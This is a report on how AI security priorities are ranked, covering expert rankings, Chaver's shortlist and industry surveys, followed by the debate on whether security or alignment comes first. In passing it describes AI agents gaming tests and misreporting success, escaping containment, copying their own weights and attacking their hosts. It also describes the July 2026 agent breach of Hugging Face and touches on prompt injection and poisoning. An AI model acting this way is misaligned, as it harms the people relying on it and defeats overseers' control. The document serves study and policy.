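A 5 is worth ten times as much as a 4 and a hundred times as much as a 3. According to Gekker and colleagues, this spacing reflects the wording of the guide participants used. A 1 has a negative value, which suggests that it meant the project would do harm.

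Suppose that ten experts all give a project a 4. It averages 10 points. If three of them change their minds and give it a 5, the average rises to 37:

(7 × 10 + 3 × 100) ÷ 10 = 37

Without the conversion, the average rating would have risen only from 4.0 to 4.3. The conversion can also reverse the order of two projects. A project with three 5s and seven 1s gets 23 points, more than double the score of a project that all ten experts rated 4.

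The steep scale makes sense if the best projects do ten times as much for security as the good ones, because an ordinary average would hide that difference. But in a group of 14, it also gives a few enthusiasts great influence, and Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that it may amplify extreme ratings.

Deterrence, the project in first place, shows how much this matters. It averaged 46.89 points, and only one set of ratings produces that figure: nine people rated it, and four gave it a 5, two a 4, two a 3 and one a 2. If one of the 5s had been a 4, deterrence would have come seventh. Its plain average is 4.0, lower than that of six other projects in the top ten. Confidential computing (running a model in sealed hardware) has the highest plain average of these, at about 4.4, because everyone who rated it gave it a 4 or a 5.

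### What the specialists called most important

These are the ten areas with the highest importance scores:

| Place | Area | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deterring states from theft and sabotage | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| 2 | Sharing threat intelligence and incident reports | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| 3 | Permissions for AI agents | 46.00 | 0.03 |
| 4 | Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 |
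| 5 | Using AI to write more secure code | 41.00 | 0.12 |
| 6 | Joint public and private investment in security | 38.50 | 0.17 |
| 7 | Auditing the security of AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| 8 | Tamper-proof hardware for model weights | 35.54 | 0.03 |
| 9 | Proofs that an AI system can't take certain actions | 35.20 | 0.03 |
| 10 | Managing the risks of AI agents | 33.14 | 0.84 |

The scores for the second area are those of its highest-rated part, in which governments pass on intelligence about threats to AI companies.

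Under a deterrence policy, a government would warn others that stealing a model's weights or attacking a data centre would bring consequences such as sanctions. Gekker and colleagues recommend a detailed internal policy, most of it classified, and a short public declaration that does not specify the exact response. They think existing US policy lets adversaries conclude that theft carries little risk. But they also caution that declaring AI systems a strategic asset might advertise how valuable and vulnerable the systems are. Another difficulty is that American agencies, which can usually work out who was behind a major cyberattack, find it harder to produce evidence that convinces the public.

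Several other areas near the top also need government involvement. AI companies can't collect foreign intelligence themselves, so they depend on officials to warn them of a planned attack. They also can't afford every defence. Gekker and colleagues estimate that a company could protect itself from moderately sophisticated attackers within about a year and from highly sophisticated ones within two or three. Protection from a state that spends billions of dollars on attacks would take at least five years and require help from national security agencies. Each extra layer costs much more than the last, and most of the benefit goes to the country as a whole, so a company has little commercial reason to pay for it.

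The list reflects who was on the panel. A panel recruited in Brazil or India would have been very unlikely to put American deterrence first, and a panel of AI researchers might have had little to say about sanctions. Gekker and colleagues recruited mostly through professional networks and concede that the result may not represent the whole field.

### How an easy project comes first

The second ranking adjusts importance for effort and for the number of groups already at work:

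cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The added 1 stands for the new project. If three groups are already at work, the new project would be the fourth, so its share under the formula is a quarter of the value.

In an invented example, one project is a special chip for storing weights. It has an importance of 40 and an effort score of 10, and three groups are already working on it. The other project is a handbook for hospitals. It has an importance of 10 and an effort score of 2, and nobody is writing one.

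Chip: 40 ÷ (10 × 4) = 1

Handbook: 10 ÷ (2 × 1) = 5

The handbook is a quarter as important as the chip, but work on it achieves five times as much for the same effort. If the other three groups stopped work, the chip would score 4, still below the handbook, because it takes much more effort.

Applied to the experts' real ratings, the formula produced a very different list:

| Place | Area | Cost-effectiveness | Importance |
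|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A hub of AI security resources | 2.29 | 8.75 |
| 2 | Specifications for top-tier red-teaming | 1.27 | 18.00 |
| 3 | Playbooks for responding to incidents | 1.00 | 11.50 |
| 4 | Managing the risks of AI agents | 0.84 | 33.14 |
| 5 | Studying how an AI system could attack its own host | 0.65 | 29.13 |
| 6 | Rules for reporting incidents | 0.59 | 32.50 |
| 7 | Technical security standards | 0.54 | 32.50 |
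| 8 | Analysing how AI hacking abilities could affect society | 0.53 | 13.18 |
| 9 | A shared vocabulary for AI security | 0.51 | 15.20 |
| 10 | Government background checks for key staff | 0.48 | 24.20 |

In red-teaming, friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. The specifications would set out how to do this with the skill and persistence of a real adversary. The rules for reporting incidents are part of the information-sharing area, which ranked second in importance.

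Effort and crowding affect this ranking far more than importance does. Among the 20 of 68 projects with published scores, importance scores vary about fivefold. The formula's divisor, which reflects effort and crowding, varies several hundredfold, from about 4 for the resource hub to roughly 2,000 for confidential computing. A project that is hard or that many groups already work on therefore has almost no chance of ranking high, however important it is.

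The hub would be a free collection of tools and training materials, with notes on what each is good for and which are out of date. One person or a small team could start it. Most raters didn't think it very important. The published scores imply that 12 people rated it: one gave it a 5, one a 4, five a 3, four a 2 and one a 1. Its first place in both lists depended on the single 5. If that rater had chosen 4, the hub's cost-effectiveness would have fallen from 2.29 to 0.33, below everything else in the table.

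The published list also omits auditing, whose score of 1.74 would put it second. Gekker and colleagues note that they left it out, but they don't explain why in their account of the method. Its presence on the importance list can't be the only reason, since risk management for AI agents appears on both lists. On the raw scores, auditing is the only project in the top ten for both importance and cost-effectiveness, so it has a stronger claim to priority than the resource hub.

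A ranking that depends on how many others are working on a project can also go out of date quickly. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to update its incident-response guidance to cover attacks on AI systems, and possibly misuse and malfunctions. The plans follow a workshop with more than 400 participants. If nobody had been working on incident playbooks when Gekker and colleagues made their count, one effort like NIST's would halve the project's score to 0.50 and move it from third place to ninth. The rank would fall because another group would have less to add, even though the playbooks would be just as useful.

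The count is uncertain because companies and intelligence agencies keep much of their security work secret. The researchers tried to find out about private projects, but a subject these organisations work on heavily can still look neglected. The formula also counts a group of three people the same as a large national programme, provided both are big enough to be included.

### Where robustness and misaligned agents come out

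None of the 20 projects with published scores is mainly about adversarial robustness, which was the core of the field ten years ago. It appears only as part of other projects. The proposed technical standards would cover jailbreaks and attacks spread over several messages, and the work on AI systems that attack their hosts includes tests of how well agents resist prompt injection.

Any robustness project among the other 48 scored no higher than 33.14 for importance and 0.48 for cost-effectiveness, because a higher score would have put it in the published tables. These limits are weak, and perhaps nobody proposed such a project. Still, the absence of robustness from the tables fits the research-funding survey, in which experts rated the two main robustness areas well below protecting weights.

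Agents that act against their developers' intentions feature much more prominently. The permissions project, ranked third for importance, would let people specify in detail what an agent may access. An agent that arranges business trips, for example, might be allowed to read an employee's calendar but not the company's payroll. The proofs project, ninth in the published list, would use mathematics to rule out particular actions by an "unaligned AI", such as copying its own weights to an outside computer. Risk management for agents would add monitoring and a way to withdraw permissions when an agent misbehaves.

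The experts also gave 29.13 points for importance to research on how an AI system could attack the infrastructure it runs on. The questionnaire described an attack "at the direction of an attacker", so the project is partly about misuse. Gekker and colleagues add that most of the work would also help if a model began such an attack by itself. In either case, defenders could face an agent with the access of a trusted employee and the speed and scale of a large group of outside hackers. Companies usually monitor staff with labour-intensive methods, which thousands of agents could overwhelm.

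All four projects would limit the damage a badly behaved agent can do, without improving its goals. The high scores show that security specialists take the danger seriously. The study's definition of AI security excludes alignment training, so the scores don't show whether these specialists would choose containment over alignment research.

The four projects differ more in ease than in importance. The permissions project and the project on proofs each score 0.03 for cost-effectiveness, compared with 0.65 for studying AI attacks on the host and 0.84 for risk management. Writing a framework or a list of possible attacks takes far less effort than building controls that withstand a capable agent.

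### Who stands to gain

Two of the study's authors co-founded Irregular and own shares in it. According to the disclosure statement, four of the study's recommendations match the company's business: red-teaming specifications, auditing, security standards, and joint public and private investment. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop, and wrote or reviewed parts of the paper. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, an agent-monitoring start-up that could benefit from the recommendations on permissions, proofs and risk management for agents. In total, seven of the 18 areas match the business of one of the two companies.

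RAND asked its independent reviewers two questions about these conflicts: whether anything in the interviews, workshop or scoring systematically favoured the authors with a stake in the result, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. The reviewers had no financial interest in the organisations that the recommendations could affect. The disclosure statement includes the questions but not the reviewers' answers.

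The workshop participants rated importance, so Irregular couldn't simply choose the order. The highest-ranked projects would bring it little income, since it can't sell a national deterrence policy and the resource hub would be free. Leaving auditing off the list of cost-effective projects worked against the company, if anything. Its influence more likely affected which projects were on the list at all and how the researchers described them, which outside reviewers would find hard to detect. The ranking of the red-teaming specifications deserves the most caution, because they came second for cost-effectiveness with a modest importance score and would expand a market in which Irregular already sells.

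### A shortlist based on neglect

Abbey Chaver, of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reached a partly similar list without a panel or a formula. Chaver looked for important security problems on which few people work, and describes the result as a personal opinion after a "relatively shallow investigation". The *AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist* has five entries:

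- keeping models and their weights secret and free from tampering;
- controlling who may use a powerful model, to prevent misuse;
- verifying what the computers in a data centre are being used for;
- using the work of AI agents safely when nobody can fully trust them;
- preventing, detecting and stopping rogue deployments, in which an AI system runs without authorisation.

Chaver estimates that about 120 people have done significant work on these problems, the equivalent of 40 to 60 working full time. Only 5 to 15 of them worked on the safe use of untrusted agents, and 1 to 5 on rogue deployments. By comparison, 150 to 200 people work on securing critical infrastructure and 120 to 150 on securing AI-written code. These are rough guesses from a list of organisations, and they leave out work that companies keep private.

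Chaver's shortlist has most in common with Gekker and colleagues' ranking by importance. Both include protecting model weights and restricting agents. But they score between 0.02 and 0.03 for cost-effectiveness in that study, while Chaver wants more people to work on them. The two differ mainly because Chaver doesn't mark a problem down for being hard. The shortlist is for people choosing a career, and an engineer who can spend ten years on tamper-proof hardware has less reason to avoid a difficult problem than a funder who wants results next year.

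AI-written code comes fifth for importance in Gekker and colleagues' ranking, but Chaver leaves it off the shortlist because so many people already work on it. The two sources disagree less than they seem to, since crowding also lowers its cost-effectiveness score there.

Specialists differ more clearly on red-teaming. Chaver considers it important but well supplied with money and talent, while Gekker and colleagues rank specifications for it among the best uses of effort. Both could be right if there are many red teams but no agreed standard for what a good one must do.

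Deterrence is missing from the shortlist because Chaver considered only work that needs information-security techniques. The agreement between the two sources is not fully independent, since Chaver cites RAND as a model for policy research and Irregular as a model for turning proposals into products.

### The National Academies' research agenda

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, are preparing their own research agenda for AI security but have not ranked anything so far. The National Science Foundation gave $250,000 for a workshop and an "issue paper" that would set out the agenda, according to its *EAGER* award record. Specialists met in Washington on 20 and 21 April 2026. D'Amico (2026), in *Securing AI Systems*, lists Microsoft, Meta and Qualcomm among the speakers' employers and says the discussions will inform the paper. In August the Academies still listed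 the paper as in progress.

The National Academies' programme *Securing AI Systems* (2026) covers much of the same ground as the RAND and Irregular study. One session was about defining AI security and agreeing on a vocabulary, a task Gekker and colleagues rank ninth for cost-effectiveness. Others dealt with modelling threats, containing agents and controlling their access, and measuring security through benchmarks and red-teaming. Another was about how far established principles, such as giving each program only the access it needs, still work for AI.

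The two efforts differ mostly in scope. The National Academies' *Toward a Research Agenda for Securing Artificial Intelligence* states that the issue paper will focus on securing AI systems rather than using AI for attack or defence. The Academies covered AI's effect on cybersecurity in a separate consultation. Galvin (2026) reports in *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* that this consultation called for better software and more effective sharing of threat intelligence, both of which also rank high in importance in Gekker and colleagues' study. Deterrence and joint investment have no session of their own in the April programme, as expected for a meeting about research.

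Adversarial robustness was probably more prominent in Washington than in the RAND and Irregular ranking, since at least five speakers had worked on it or on adversarial machine learning more broadly. According to the programme, one of them, Apostol Vassilev of NIST, proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every prompt from an attacker who adapts to them. A company that accepts this result would have to plan for successful jailbreaks and limit what a model can do afterwards, for instance through the permissions that RAND and Irregular's specialists ranked third.

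## What engineers and security staff in companies put first

People who build, buy or defend AI systems for a living mostly worry about wrong answers and ordinary cybersecurity. Since 2020, researchers have repeatedly found that engineers give low priority to attacks on the models themselves. In McKinsey's survey of about 500 organisations in the winter of 2025–26, 74 per cent of respondents called inaccuracy a relevant risk of AI, and 72 per cent called cybersecurity one. The survey did not offer alignment as an option. For every risk listed, fewer organisations were acting on it than considered it relevant, and the gap was widest for AI taking unintended actions.

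### Engineers and attacks on models

For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed staff at 28 organisations about attacks on their machine-learning systems. All the authors worked at Microsoft, which sells machine-learning services. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in fields such as finance, health care, government or cybersecurity. At each organisation, the team spoke to the developer in charge of the models and the person responsible for security. In some smaller organisations, one person held both roles.

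All 28 organisations called the security of their AI important to the business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. One analyst said that the main threats were targeted phishing emails and malware, and that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to protect their models. (The paper's introduction gives 25 out of 28, which doesn't match its own results.)

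The team then went through a list of attacks and asked which one would hurt the organisation most:

| Attack | What the attacker does | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Plants bad examples in the training data | 10 |
| Model stealing | Copies a model by asking it many questions | 6 |
| Model inversion | Reconstructs private training data from a model's answers | 4 |
| Backdoor | Hides a trigger in a model that later sets off chosen behaviour | 4 |
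| Membership inference | Works out whether a particular record was in the training data | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | Changes an input slightly so that the model misreads it | 2 |

The votes total 29, one more than the number of organisations, so there is a small error somewhere. Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning came first because people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to post offensive messages. They also write that organisations care most about breaches of privacy, but the two attacks that expose training data together got seven votes, fewer than poisoning alone. Adversarial examples, the classic problem in academic research, got only two votes.

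Most of these organisations worked in security-sensitive fields, and all had fairly mature machine-learning programmes, so typical companies were probably even less prepared. Kumar and colleagues called for red teams and for playbooks on responding to attacks. Six years later, Gekker and colleagues ranked both near the top of their list of cost-effective projects.

Some engineers defend their models without thinking of it as security. In the 15 interviews for *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), 13 people mentioned an ordinary defence such as encryption or passwords, and eight mentioned one specific to machine learning. Those eight had often added it as a normal step in building a model, without connecting it with attackers. A survey question about whether companies "secure" their machine learning could therefore miss some of these defences.

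In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners with an anonymous questionnaire. They recruited many respondents by direct message in online communities for machine-learning practitioners. Eighty-two per cent said they knew about machine learning, 35 per cent about security and 29 per cent about attacks on machine learning.

The questionnaire opened with a question about the most pressing security challenges in respondents' daily work, before any mention of particular attacks. Respondents most often mentioned concerns about data (52 mentions), such as leaks or the difficulty of sharing data safely. Ordinary security problems, such as access control, came next with 35. Attacks on machine learning got 21, about one in seven of all mentions. Some vaguer answers, such as "data security", may also have referred to these attacks, since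 poisoning works through data.

Few respondents had seen a real attack on a model. Twenty-four (17 per cent) said someone had got round their AI systems at least once, but only five described an attack on machine learning. In one case, workers labelling training data at a partner company feared that automation would replace them and stalled or sabotaged the work. Two others involved image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, which the respondents doubted were deliberate.

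Grosse and colleagues also described individual attacks and asked participants how relevant each was. Fourteen dismissed poisoning because no outsider could reach their training data, and eight doubted that anyone would want to try it. Those who took model stealing seriously mostly feared losing intellectual property or helping a competitor. These reasons are sensible; for example, a company that trains a model on its own clinical studies has less to fear from poisoning than one that collects data from the open web.

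Lack of knowledge probably affects the ratings too. Respondents who knew about attacks on machine learning rated them as more relevant, although people who were already worried may have been more likely to study the subject. Five respondents who dismissed attacks on a finished model's inputs confused them with attacks on its training data. As a check, the team also asked about an attack it had invented, which respondents rated as clearly less relevant than the real ones, though some still reported high concern about it.

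Researchers had mostly blamed missing knowledge for the lack of defences. For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed practitioners to find out what else stood in the way. They found three main barriers: companies offer little motivation or education, practitioners can't judge how much risk they face, and organisations reward other goals. If a manager judges a data scientist by her model's accuracy and whether she delivers it on time, she has little to gain from spending a month on defences against an attack whose likelihood neither of them can estimate, even if she knows how to build them.

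*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites earlier interviews in which Boenisch and colleagues similarly found that practitioners had little awareness of security threats because making the product work came first. The paper also includes new industry interviews, inspired by those of Kumar and colleagues, to test whether time, money and ethics affect the adoption of defences.

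### Developers of AI agents

Agents give attackers more to exploit than a model that only sorts images does, but their developers still tend to put other problems first. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), teams that run agents in their businesses told interviewers they put quality and correctness ahead of security. They relied on the overall system design for security, for instance by letting an agent read files but not change them.

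The same study's survey found that 69 per cent of agents retrieve confidential data and 52 per cent serve the company's own employees. An agent that only staff can use is less exposed to hostile users, but it is still open to prompt injection through the emails and web pages it reads. Making the agent read-only stops it from deleting records but doesn't necessarily stop it from revealing them. Both precautions are useful, but they protect less as companies open their agents to customers.

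*The Perils of Agency* (2026) has developers of agent products rank risks from a longer list. Four of the participants show how varied the answers were:

- A solution architect in the public sector listed "function calling hallucination" first, in which an agent makes a faulty call to a software tool. Attacks on the agent's external resources came next.
- A strategist in sales and marketing began with redundant actions and put attacks on external resources fourth.
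- An AI engineer in the public sector listed no attacks at all and included incomplete testing and actions that nobody can explain or trace.
- A research scientist in information technology began with agents that share confidential information with users, and ended with attacks on external resources.

Four people are too few to establish what developers in general think, but their lists show why developers may rank security below correctness without deciding that it is unimportant. Developers see an agent repeat a step or call the wrong tool during ordinary testing, whereas an attack may never come or may go unnoticed.

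### What security leaders fear from AI

According to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*, the 804 respondents to the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) came from 92 countries and included top executives, academics, and cybersecurity leaders from civil society and the public sector. Ninety-four per cent expected AI to be the most significant driver of change in cybersecurity in the coming year. That figure doesn't show whether they expected the change to be good or bad, since defenders use AI too.

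Another of the World Economic Forum's headline figures is that 87 per cent of respondents identified AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025. The chart behind this figure shows whether respondents thought each risk had increased or decreased, so the 87 per cent would include someone who saw a slight rise in AI vulnerabilities and a sharp rise in fraud. *New Report*, a Forum press release, says more cautiously that 87 per cent "experienced rising AI-related vulnerabilities".

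A separate question about generative AI is more useful for ranking. Thirty-four per cent of respondents named data leaks as a leading concern for 2026, and 29 per cent named the "advancement of adversarial capabilities". This phrase means that attackers become more capable with the help of AI, which is a matter of misuse rather than adversarial robustness. A year earlier, the order was reversed, with 47 per cent naming attackers' capabilities and 22 per cent naming data leaks.

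The Forum interprets the reversal as a shift in concern from attackers who use AI to leaks of a company's own data. An employee can cause such a leak without any attacker by pasting a customer's file into a public chatbot. The change may also reflect wider use of AI at work, since executives whose staff had barely used chatbots would have had less reason to worry about what they typed into them.

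Respondents' jobs also affect how they rank cyber threats more broadly. The Forum found that heads of information security worried most about ransomware, malicious software that locks up data until the victim pays, while chief executives worried most about fraud. A survey with more chief executives could therefore produce a different top threat even if nobody changed their mind.

The share of companies with a process for assessing the security of AI tools before use rose from 37 per cent in 2025 to 64 per cent in 2026. In 2026, 40 per cent of companies reviewed tools periodically, 24 per cent checked them only once, and about a third had no process. A single check can soon be out of date, because a supplier can replace the model inside a product without changing the product's name or appearance.

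The organisations reported these figures themselves, and the figures don't show how thorough the checks are. A long questionnaire for the supplier and a serious attempt to break into the tool could both count as an assessment. The Forum also reports that 77 per cent of organisations use AI for cybersecurity, most often to detect phishing. If everyone answered both questions, at least 13 per cent defend themselves with AI but have no process for checking whether AI tools are secure.

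The 64 per cent is not directly comparable with Kumar and colleagues' finding that only three of 25 organisations secured their machine learning, because the Forum asked about any process for assessing tools, while Kumar and colleagues asked about protection against specialised attacks. A company that checks passwords and data storage could count towards the 64 per cent and still have no defence against a poisoned model.

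### Inaccuracy and cybersecurity at the top

McKinsey's surveys cover a wider range of risks than the Forum's. For McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), the company surveyed approximately 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026. The respondents were responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk management or investment decisions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from the university's institute for human-centred AI, gives the detailed results and notes that nobody from China took part. These are nine of the 15 risks on the list:

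| Risk | Consider it relevant | Actively mitigate it | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% | 3 |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% | 11 |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 53% | 10 |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% | 10 |
| Intellectual property infringement | 51% | 40% | 11 |
| Autonomous or unintended actions | 44% | 29% | 15 |
| Explainability | 36% | 23% | 13 |
| National security | 12% | 6% | 6 |
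| Physical safety | 7% | 5% | 2 |

Inaccuracy and cybersecurity are practically tied, since a two-point difference means little in a sample of this size. A year earlier, cybersecurity was ahead by 66 per cent to 60. Inaccuracy has a clearer lead in the share of organisations working on it, which is almost as large as the share that consider it relevant. This may be because inaccuracy is easy to notice and a product that gives wrong answers loses customers.

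McKinsey says action lags especially far behind awareness on intellectual property and privacy, but the figures Stanford HAI published show a larger gap for autonomous or unintended actions. If every organisation that mitigates a risk also considers it relevant, about a third of those that consider such actions relevant are not mitigating them, compared with about 15 per cent for cybersecurity. This risk was new in the survey, so there is no earlier figure to show whether companies are catching up.

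Companies' fears also differ from the harm they have suffered. According to IDM's *McKinsey*, a news report on the consultancy's general AI survey of 2025, 30 per cent of respondents had experienced harm from inaccurate AI and 10 per cent had had cybersecurity problems. Companies worry about cybersecurity almost as much as inaccuracy, even though far fewer have had problems with it. The two surveys had different samples, but the contrast is large. Companies may be overestimating the danger, or they may reasonably worry more about a rare break-in than about frequent small mistakes. Some break-ins also go unnoticed, so the 10 per cent figure may be too low.

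In the same winter survey, 62 per cent named security and risk concerns as a main obstacle to using agents at full scale, compared with 38 per cent each for technical limitations and uncertainty about regulation. The answer combines security with every other kind of risk, so it doesn't show how many companies hold back specifically because of attackers.

Other consultancies report similar worries. Three-quarters of senior leaders at large corporations told KPMG they were worried about the cybersecurity and privacy risks of AI tools, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Deloitte (2026) found that 74 per cent of companies plan to use agents within two years, but only 21 per cent have a mature system for governing them. KPMG, Deloitte and McKinsey all advise companies on AI, so they gain business when companies' controls lag behind their plans. Companies also judge for themselves whether their systems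 are "mature", and a careless company may apply a lower standard than a cautious one.

In McKinsey's larger survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) questioned 1,719 people in 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June 2026. They asked only which AI-related risks respondents' organisations were working to mitigate, and weighted the answers by each country's contribution to world output.

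This time, cybersecurity appeared as two items: the use of AI to manipulate people and the use of AI to exploit technical flaws. As worded, both concern misuse by attackers. No item specifically covers the theft of a company's own model or prompt injection against its agents, so a company that spends heavily on either would have to report the work under another heading or leave it out.

Tinkoff and colleagues compared 92 "high performers" with 1,429 other respondents. High performers attribute at least 5 per cent of their organisation's operating profit to AI and say it has brought significant value. They were much more likely to report working to prevent the exploitation of technical flaws and unauthorised or unintended actions. They were also more than three times as likely to be scaling agents in most parts of the business, so they had more agents to control and more to lose if one went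 wrong. The comparison therefore doesn't show that managing risk makes AI profitable.

### Why alignment is missing from companies' lists

Most of these surveys cover risks to the respondent's own organisation, and companies answer with those risks in mind. McKinsey's winter list included some wider dangers, such as harm to national security, but only 12 per cent of respondents considered that relevant. If the list had included "loss of control over advanced AI", a bank or a supermarket chain might well not have ticked it either, even if its managers thought the danger to humanity was real.

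Some researchers also excluded alignment from the start. Kumar and colleagues limited their interviews to failures caused by an attacker, so the people they interviewed had no chance to rank reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted.

Companies that buy AI may also regard such problems as their supplier's job. Ten of the 28 organisations that Kumar and colleagues studied used machine learning as a service, and one respondent expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. A company that rents a language model today has even less say in how the developer trains the model's goals. It can't redo the training, but it can choose another supplier or restrict what the model may do.

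Inaccuracy is a poor proxy for misalignment in these lists. An accounting assistant that invents an invoice number has made a mistake, but the mistake doesn't suggest that it is pursuing the wrong goal. The two categories do overlap to some extent. If a coding agent deletes its tests and reports success, a manager may record the false report as an inaccuracy and never ask why the agent made it.

"Unauthorised or unintended action" comes closer. McKinsey says companies now have to deal with systems "doing the wrong thing" as well as saying it, for example by misusing tools or exceeding their limits. But a single incident can have different causes. Suppose an agent emails a customer database to an outside address. It may have chosen this as the quickest way to finish its task, which would be a failure of alignment. A prompt injection may have triggered the email, which would be a failure of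 adversarial robustness. Or an administrator may have entered the wrong address, in which case the agent followed its instructions.

Tighter permissions would limit the damage in all three cases, so a company may not need to know the cause before it acts. The specialists surveyed by Gekker and colleagues also made tighter permissions a priority. Unintended actions, which 44 per cent of organisations consider relevant, include those of misaligned agents, but nobody asked these organisations how much of their worry is about alignment. McKinsey had finished both surveys before the agent breaches of July 2026.

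## Why some researchers and laboratory leaders put security first and others alignment

People who put AI security first usually argue that no other safeguard lasts without it, because a thief who copies a model's weights can train away its good behaviour. People who put alignment first reply that a secured model with the wrong goals is still dangerous, and that models are getting better at defeating security controls. Both sides could find support in an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI had failed to contain the agents and the agents had been trying to cheat.

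### What experts have ranked and what they haven't

Experts who call one danger urgent often don't say whether another matters less. Sella Nevo (2025) made the case for security in *The AI Security Landscape*, a talk with Dan Lahav on 8 February 2025. Nevo directed a research centre at RAND, and Lahav ran Pattern Labs, the security company now called Irregular. Lahav said the most advanced AI should be secured because "you can't be safe if you're not secure". He was arguing that security is necessary for safety, and didn't claim that it is enough or that it matters more than alignment. He had a commercial interest in the answer, since his company sells security work.

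Yoshua Bengio evidently takes both misuse and loss of control seriously, and he does not rank one above the other in the statements cited here. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, a talk of 22 April about the dangers of AI agents, Bengio (2025) warned of deception, self-preservation and loss of control. He proposed monitoring agents with "Scientist AIs", which would try to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview about a new report on AI risks before the Indian AI summit of February 2026, he said that AI's ability to help hackers had grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block such use. According to Lahav, Bengio had also made a strong case for securing advanced AI.

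A warning from the computer scientist Stuart Russell also doesn't rank security against alignment. According to Tristan Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, Russell warned in February 2026 that the race between technology companies could risk human extinction. A race could do that by putting dangerous tools in the hands of terrorists or by producing AI that nobody can control.

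80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, has ranked losing control of AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. It repeats this view in *'Warning shots' for AI*, written after the July breach. It thinks losing control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years, and it sees the events of 2026 as evidence for arguments that used to be theoretical.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, start instead by asking what kind of thing AI is. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming independent beings, and they reject the idea of AI as "a separate species". They offer this view as a description of today's AI, a prediction about its future, and advice on how to treat it. The view gives people less reason to fear a machine with its own plans, but it isn't a ranking of security above alignment.

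### Is security a precondition for everything else?

Lahav said that removing many of a model's safeguards is fairly straightforward for someone who has the weights, so even a complete solution to alignment wouldn't keep a stolen model safe.

Theft is hard to prevent, Nevo explained. After talking to about 30 experts, Nevo's team listed 38 kinds of attack and described five levels of protection. A company at the third level is broadly safe from criminals but not from governments, and it would need the fifth to be safe from China. Governments may also know methods of attack that nobody else does. Since the Second World War, some had been reading information from the radiation that electronic equipment gives off, a technique that a researcher described publicly only in 1985.

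The argument shows that security is necessary, but that doesn't mean it should get the next dollar. Suppose that things go well only if the weights stay safe and the model is aligned, and that the two are independent:

chance of a good outcome = chance that the weights stay safe × chance that the model is aligned

If the weights have a 50 per cent chance of staying safe and the model has an 80 per cent chance of being aligned, the chance of a good outcome is 40 per cent. Ten more points of security raise it to 48 per cent, while ten more points of alignment raise it only to 45. If the two starting figures are swapped, improving alignment helps more. When both are necessary, the weaker one deserves more effort, provided they are equally hard to improve. Lahav's argument therefore supports putting security first only for someone who already thinks security is further behind. The formula also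 underestimates the chance of a good outcome, because not every thief would cause a disaster.

The value of guarding the weights also depends on what other models are available. In his 3 August essay *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) puts any American technical lead at a few months. He points to Kimi K3, a free and open Chinese model that he considers a rival to the best American ones. If he is right, a company that protects its weights perfectly delays criminals by months, which helps mainly if defenders use the time to repair their software. Some copying also doesn't require stealing the weights. Nevo mentioned OpenAI's accusation that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used the output of OpenAI's models to build its own.

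A more basic reply is that the guarded model may itself be the danger. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, was one of three outsiders who investigated the July breach. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), she called concentrating only on securing test environments a "losing battle". She argued that agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motives, will try their hardest to find the remaining holes. Lahav thinks alignment can't last without security, but if Cotra is right, security also needs alignment to last, because the model being guarded becomes one of the attackers.

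Both can be right, because Lahav was mainly worried about foreign spies and Cotra about AI agents. Lahav's definition of AI security also includes containing AI systems, so they disagree partly about who should do that work.

Cotra's prediction assumes that defences improve more slowly than agents do. Defenders can also use better models, and OpenAI now plans to have its own models test its barriers continuously. But a company that uses AI for defence has to be able to trust it. Cotra and her fellow investigators had so much material to read that they relied on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack. They don't think it deceived them, but Cotra told Axios that they had no way to confirm this.

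### Does misuse come first because it comes sooner?

A fraudster or hacker needs only a capable model that follows instructions, and such models exist. A takeover by AI would need systems that can act on their own for a long time and resist attempts to stop them. Someone who expects such systems to take years may reasonably want to deal with criminal misuse first.

The order in which dangers arrive doesn't settle the order of the work, though. What matters is when the work has to begin:

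latest start = arrival of the danger − time needed to prepare

A later danger can need work sooner if its solution takes longer to develop. If serious misuse is two years away and defences take one year to build, that work can wait another year. But if loss of control is six years away and a solution takes eight, alignment work should have begun two years ago. An earlier danger isn't necessarily worse, either. A wave of fraud next year may do far less harm than a loss of control ten years later.

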